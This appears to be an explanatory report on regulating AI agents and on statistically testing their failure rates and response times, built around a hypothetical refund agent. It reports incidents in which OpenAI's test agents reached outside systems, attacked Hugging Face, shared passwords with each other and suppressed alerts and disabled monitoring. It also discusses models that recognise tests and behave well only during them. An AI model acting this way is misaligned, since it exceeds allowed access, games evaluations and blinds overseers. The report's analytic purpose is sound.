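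The equivalent for other industries is ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose parts were still drafts in 2025. It is meant to turn the international technical report on functional safety and AI into requirements, with guidance and worked examples. That report sorts AI technology into three classes: existing safety standards are enough for Class I, additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. A large language model that issues commands to a chemical plant would be hard to place in any class but Class III. An engineer would struggle to certify such a system, though the classification doesn't forbid it.

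A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. It is much broader than Regulation No. 157, which covers only lane keeping. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, a safety case for the vehicle, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. The systems would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is demanding and reasonable, but nobody knows the crash rate of such drivers, as Waymo has pointed out about its own benchmark. Assessors will have to rely on judgement, or on models of how such a driver would react in particular situations.

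### Weapons with predictable effects

Predictability is an explicit criterion in proposals for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians, and a commander can't meet either requirement without being able to predict what a weapon will do.

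The ICRC's criterion concerns a weapon's effects, which this report calls outcomes. The user of an autonomous weapon often doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The ICRC would therefore also restrict the weapons that remain legal to certain types of target, and limit the time, area and scale of their use. A weapon that can attack only radar stations, within ten square kilometres of empty sea, for one hour, has fairly predictable effects even if nobody can predict exactly when or where it will strike. The ICRC also asks for human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time, so its proposal covers response as well as prediction.

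The word "sufficiently" is a weakness in the proposal, because an engineer with test records may be able to predict a weapon that a lieutenant in the field cannot. The ICRC's reasoning suggests that the lieutenant must be able to predict it, since the person who launches the attack has to make the legal judgement. An enemy will also try to create conditions in which the weapon has never operated, so even good results from tests under friendly conditions would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

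The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and tests showing that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. The directive gives no figures for these requirements and doesn't ban any category of weapon for being unpredictable. It is internal policy, which the Pentagon can change.

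A group of government experts has discussed these weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. This is closer to the ICRC's second proposal than to its proposed ban. The group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an instrument. More than 150 states supported the effort in a General Assembly committee vote in late 2025, but the group decides by consensus, so a few military powers can block a binding rule.

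### Withdrawing agents until somebody fixes them

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed something for civilian AI that is close to the ICRC's ban. After reports of incidents with Anthropic's agents, he argued in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) that companies should withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as carmakers recall cars with defective brakes. He thinks asking companies only for more disclosure is useless, and compares it to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes.

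The time budget supports his position because some failures of an open-ended agent, such as leaking a customer list, are both hard to foresee and too quick to stop. People can avoid those failures only by not running the system. A recall also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the test results. An inspector can check whether an agent is open-ended and has internet access without measuring its predictability.

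The proposal has a serious gap, though. A recall from the market would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were in an internal evaluation. A recall would also remove many agents that work within strict limits, unless "open-ended" were defined narrowly. For example, an agent that can search the web but can write only to its own folder is far less dangerous than one that holds passwords. Finally, a temporary recall needs a test for when the agents may return, and no accepted test exists for agents as it does for brakes.

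With a numerical threshold, a company would know beforehand what it has to achieve, buyers could compare products, and a provider could not call whatever result it got appropriate. Waymo's record shows that such a number can be meaningful when there is a good measure of exposure and a human benchmark, but software agents have neither. A limit of one failure per 10,000 actions would count a misspelt email and a deleted database equally, and a company could meet it by dividing its agent's work into more actions.

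Thresholds are more promising for particular harms and for response times. A regulator could require that an AI agent that makes payments lose its access within ten seconds of an alarm, and an inspector could check this with a stopwatch. Verifying a very low failure rate is much harder because it takes very many test cases.

### Requiring processes

People can require a process even if they can't predict what the system will do. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus calls for industry standards that evolve over time. He compares this to finance, where a firm that doesn't follow best practice is in violation. He says security companies were laughing at OpenAI's mistakes as "amateur hour".

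The July incident supports this approach. A rule requiring a working monitor on every evaluation of a dangerous ability would have made OpenAI run its existing monitors on the evaluations that went wrong, without anyone having to forecast what the agents might do. Marcus quotes David Robinson, a former AI company employee, who says the industry still operates too much like a start-up, with internal controls "nowhere near" what people expect of a nuclear power station.

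A company can follow a process and still get the decision wrong. An auditor with a checklist might have approved every step of OpenAI's response to the alarm of 27 June, even though staff let the evaluation continue. A process rule is therefore much stronger if it also specifies who must stop the system and under what conditions, as the rules for automated lane keeping do.

### Liability for foreseeable harm

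The state can make companies pay for harm they should have foreseen, instead of prescribing precautions in advance. The argument for this is that developers know their systems far better than legislators do, and a company that expects to pay for its failures will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Liability also doesn't require a new statute for each new kind of agent.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law over the Hugging Face attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (interference with rights a community shares).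 The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27.

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers it "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability in law usually concerns the general kind of harm, so a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July for a reason that turned out to be mistaken. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building". OpenAI had set its agents to practise hacking with some safeguards off and had noticed forbidden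 internet access in May, so it could have foreseen the risk that they might reach outside systems without being told to.

OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first reply is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a weak defence against the claim that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

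Liability may give companies an incentive to publish less about their failures, or not to look for them, because their disclosures can be used against them. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure in October that internal agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Mandatory reporting with a broad definition of an incident would weaken that incentive, so reporting laws and liability work better together. Liability also depends on somebody discovering the harm, and the organizations that Anthropic's models breached did not notice the breaches.

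The size of the penalty is also hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety, the total could reach billions. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices and to order changes to them. Such an order could require a dangerous evaluation to be stopped within a set number of minutes, which none of the AI laws described here does.

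## Testing whether a system meets a requirement

A court or regulator that sets a numerical limit also has to decide what evidence will show that a system meets it. For a failure rate, the simplest evidence is a long series of trials without a failure.

### How many trials a failure rate takes

Suppose the refund shop requires its agent to get fewer than one refund in 10,000 wrong. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop wants an agent exactly at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck:

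(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1/10,000, this gives 29,956 trials. When p is small, the number of trials is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. This is different from a 95% probability that the agent being tested is good enough.

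If the shop wants to allow one failure, the chance of none or one must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

That takes about 47,400 trials. The longer test is fairer to good agents.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 29,956 trials with no failure | Chance of passing 47,400 trials with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% |

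An agent whose failure rate is half the limit will usually fail either test, so a developer who wants to pass needs a much better one. The shop also has to choose the number of allowed failures beforehand. If it starts with the shorter test and extends it to 47,400 trials after seeing one failure, an agent at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Miles and flight hours

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the formula to self-driving cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people died on the road for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

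Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so only about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be needed to show that the injury rate is below its limit.

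Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish a car's safety against fatal crashes by test-driving it before release. Waymo's present fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but it carries passengers, so this driving happens after release and doesn't change that conclusion.

Testing whether an aircraft system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Flying nonstop, a single aircraft would need about 342,000 years to complete those hours, and 10,000 aircraft would need about 34 years.

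### Why more testing does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the extrapolation reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

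Bugs get harder to find because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also give a simple rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

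t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing, and its record gives very little assurance about the next million.

These arguments don't depend on how a program works inside, so they also apply to neural networks, but they concern extreme targets. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their target takes only 1.3 years. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limit that others had read into their work, because what people can show depends on the system and the evidence. Testing a refund agent against a limit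 of one in 10,000 is quite feasible.

### What can replace some of the trials

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains how *conservative Bayesian inference* can take these reasons into account without requiring a complete set of beliefs. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below some figure, and the method uses the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits this belief.

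Suppose the shop has confidence θ that its agent fails at most once in 100,000 refunds. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is otherwise just above one in 10,000. To become 95% sure that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000, the shop needs

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / 0.00009

trials without a failure.

| Confidence before testing | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
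| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

As the last row shows, anyone confident enough can skip the test, which is dangerous if the confidence isn't justified. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has worked in all n of its previous uses, someone with no other information should expect it to work next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. This assumes the next product is like the earlier ones, which is hard to argue for a new language model.

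Simulation makes it easier to run many trials, but the results are only valid if the simulated claims resemble real ones and somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the answer key had become more important as a result. If the shop's reviewers notice only 39% of wrong refunds, as the programmers did with silent defects, then 29,956 trials in which they notice no errors support an upper limit of only about one wrong refund in 3,900 claims.

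A tester can also choose trials that provide more evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a skilled attack that gets a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test requests used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. But the tester has to know both percentages, because an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

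Staged exposure replaces some testing before release with careful use afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical path: tests on stored cases, simulated stress tests, replay in a digital copy of the system, shadow mode, a small live trial, and full release once the developers have tested monitoring and rollback. In shadow mode, the new system records what it would have done while the old one still acts. If a system has run for time t₀ without a failure, its chance of running for a further time t without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A stage one tenth as long as the clean record so far therefore has a 91% chance of passing without a failure. Each clean stage lengthens the record, so the next stage can be somewhat longer at the same risk.

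*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) defends releasing a car whose expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, if feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty. This assumes that society can tolerate the early failures and that developers learn from them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Releasing a system while its safety is still uncertain suits one that issues refunds much better than one that can delete a database, because the first mistaken deletion may be irreversible.

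Developers also need detailed records to learn from early use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that count a safety monitor's failures without recording whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. Assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The shop's log should therefore distinguish refunds the agent wrongly paid from those it wrongly refused.

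A safety case combines test results, proofs, simulations and records in one written argument. It assumes that together these support the claim. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development record followed by a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. A safety case is still useful because its writers have to state such assumptions, which critics can then challenge one at a time.

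### Where the arithmetic breaks for AI

Trials are worth less when they resemble each other. If test cases come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then N cases are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose the shop writes 3,000 claims and rewords each in ten ways, with a correlation of 0.5. Its 30,000 cases are worth about 5,500, and a perfect result supports a limit of only about one in 1,800.

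Real benchmarks can lose much more information to correlation. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the average correlation among them is 0.90. Forty of its questions therefore give about as much information as one independent question, and the whole benchmark gives as much as about 130. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 answers to 350 prompts gave as much information as about 1,716 independent answers.

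The shop can't estimate this correlation from a test in which nothing fails, because the results don't vary. It has to use an earlier test or make an assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes an assumption, using a conservative Bayesian calculation that includes the unknown chance that one failure follows another.

Test results support fewer attempts in use when an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tests of dangerous tasks with several milestones, in which testers start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use. The results support that claim for up to 169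 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left files and passwords for each other on a message board, which is much closer to keeping milestones than to starting over.

All these calculations are also valid only if the system and its use stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini making this point in defence of Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. Suppose the refund agent fails on one in 200 claims that involve two currencies and on no others. If two-currency claims make up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit. If the shop then expands abroad and these claims rise to 10% of the total, the rate is one in 2,000, five times the limit.

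Old evidence may keep some of its value after such a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives past failure-free operation a weight instead of accepting or discarding all of it. In a simplified example, 30,000 refunds processed without failure in the home market, given a weight of 0.2, would count as 6,000. Whoever sets the weight has to justify it with something other than the agent's record in the home market.

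A model update requires new tests, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each new version with the old one and keeping the safety case current. A comparison takes less work than a full test, but it can easily miss a new kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

Models that recognize tests cause the most serious problem, because additional trials may not help. Suppose an unacceptable agent has a chance q of recognizing the whole test and behaving well throughout. The chance that it passes is then

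q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ,

which never falls below q. If q is 30%, the agent passes at least 30% of the time, even with a million trials.

Experiments support the idea that recognizing a test can change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. But q is hard to measure. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell test records from records of real use. Questions that worked very well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so a low score may mean only that the researchers asked badly. The ranking could also change depending on which model had produced the real-use records.

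### Testing the forecasts

An operator can test forecasts for single cases in the following way:

1. Freeze the assessor, the agent and the threshold above which the agent may handle a claim alone.
2. Collect new claims that played no part in training or in choosing the threshold.
3. Store a forecast for each claim before the agent starts.
4. Run the agent on every claim in a copy of the payment system, including the claims the assessor would send to an employee.
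5. Have reviewers who can't see the forecasts mark the results.

Step 4 matters because most failures should be among the rejected claims. Without those claims, nobody could tell whether the assessor separates good cases from bad ones.

To check calibration, the operator sorts the forecasts into groups and compares the average forecast c̄ in each group with the observed success rate ȳ. Rabanser and colleagues use the weighted average of the differences, where group b contains n_b of the N cases:

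Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

The operator should also check each group of claims separately, because many easy claims can hide a bad group. If 300 claims each have a forecast of 99%, about three should fail. Nine or more would fail by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the operator should then suspect the forecasts. Checking a forecast of 99.99% takes as much testing as checking any other one-in-10,000 rate.

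A discrimination score compares successes with failures, so its precision depends mainly on the number of whichever is rarer. A score of 0.8 from a test with ten failures has a margin of error of at least about 0.1, however many successes there were.

The failure rate among accepted claims matters most to the shop. If the assessor accepts 80% of claims, the operator needs about 37,400 new claims to get 29,956 accepted ones. The requirement should also set a minimum share of accepted claims, since an assessor that rejects everything never lets a failure through.

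An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the best must account for the extra chances of a lucky result. A simple correction for 20 thresholds divides the allowed 5% by 20, which raises the number of accepted claims required without a failure to about 59,900 for each threshold. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) also tests its candidate rules together, then selects the passing rule that lets the AI release the most answers. Its guarantee limits the chance of choosing a rule whose error rate among released answers is too high, but holds only if new cases resemble those in the trial.

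### Drills for the response

To test response time, someone has to cause a failure on purpose and time the whole response. In the refund shop, a test program could send wrong refunds to the payment system, using fake money. The timer starts at the first wrong payment and stops once the payment system is refusing all further ones. Stopping the timer when the monitor sends its shutdown command would miss any payments still on their way.

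If the monitor never detects the fault, the drill counts as a failure, because an average over only the detected faults would leave out the worst cases. Drills should come at random times, including nights, weekends and the busiest hours, without warning the staff. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the time to detect and contain each fault, and how many dangerous actions the controls intercept before those actions have an outside effect.

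To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of responses meet the deadline, the shop needs 299 successful drills in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If it allows one late response, it needs 473 drills. An automatic chain that takes 15 seconds could complete 299 drills in about 75 minutes. It's better to spread them over several weeks, though, because drills on one quiet night all test the same conditions.

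A chain that includes a person is far slower to test. At one surprise drill a week, 299 drills would take almost six years, and the staff would change in the meantime. A year of weekly successes supports a claim of only about 94% reliability. More frequent drills would shorten the test but keep the staff unusually alert, so the results would be weaker evidence of how they would respond to a real failure after months of quiet.

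Drills cover only the faults somebody thought to inject. To claim 99% for each kind of fault, the shop needs 299 successes for each kind.

### A sample requirement for a refund agent

The following requirement is only an illustration. Its numbers suit the hypothetical shop, where an employee costs €25 an hour and takes two minutes to review a refund.

| Clause | Requirement | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
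| Operating conditions | The agent handles only orders in euros, up to €200 and at most 30 days old. A separate program sends all others to an employee. | Claims just inside and just outside each limit | Low |
| Failure rate | Fewer than one accepted claim in 10,000 ends in a refund of the wrong amount, to the wrong person or without entitlement, at 95% confidence. | 29,956 independent accepted claims with no failure | About 1,000 staff hours |
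| Forecast quality | The assessor accepts at least 80% of claims, reaches a discrimination of 0.8, and has a lower Brier score than a forecast of the average. | Frozen forecasts on the same claims, plus about 7,500 rejected ones | About 250 more staff hours |
| Detection delay | The monitor raises an alarm within 10 seconds of a refund that does not match its order, in at least 99% of cases. | 299 unannounced drills in a row | Low |
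| Response time | The last payment leaves no more than 5 seconds after the alarm, in at least 99% of cases. | The same 299 drills | Low |
| Retesting | The shop repeats every affected test after a change to the model, instructions, tools, monitor or returns policy, or if the mix of claims changes by more than a stated amount. | Comparison of version records and claim statistics | Low to check, high to obey |

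The clauses that take little work to test mostly concern simple programs and a short chain of events that the shop can trigger at any time. The ones that take a lot of work concern the neural network's rare mistakes, which testers have to wait for and people have to recognize. The detection clause is easy to test partly because it leaves out refunds that match an order but are still wrong. A clause covering those would require the shop to check returned goods in the warehouse, and its deadline would be measured in days.

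The retesting clause could make this requirement too expensive. If the model's supplier updates it every month, repeating the failure-rate test costs about €300,000 a year. At 10,000 refunds a day and €40 each, an agent that got one refund in 1,000 wrong would lose the shop only about €146,000 a year. The shop would do better to set the maximum failure rate at one in 1,000 and rely on the monitor and a spending limit to contain a sudden fault. Testing for that rate takes 2,995 trials and costs about €2,500 per version. The customer database still needs a permission gate, which the shop can check directly.
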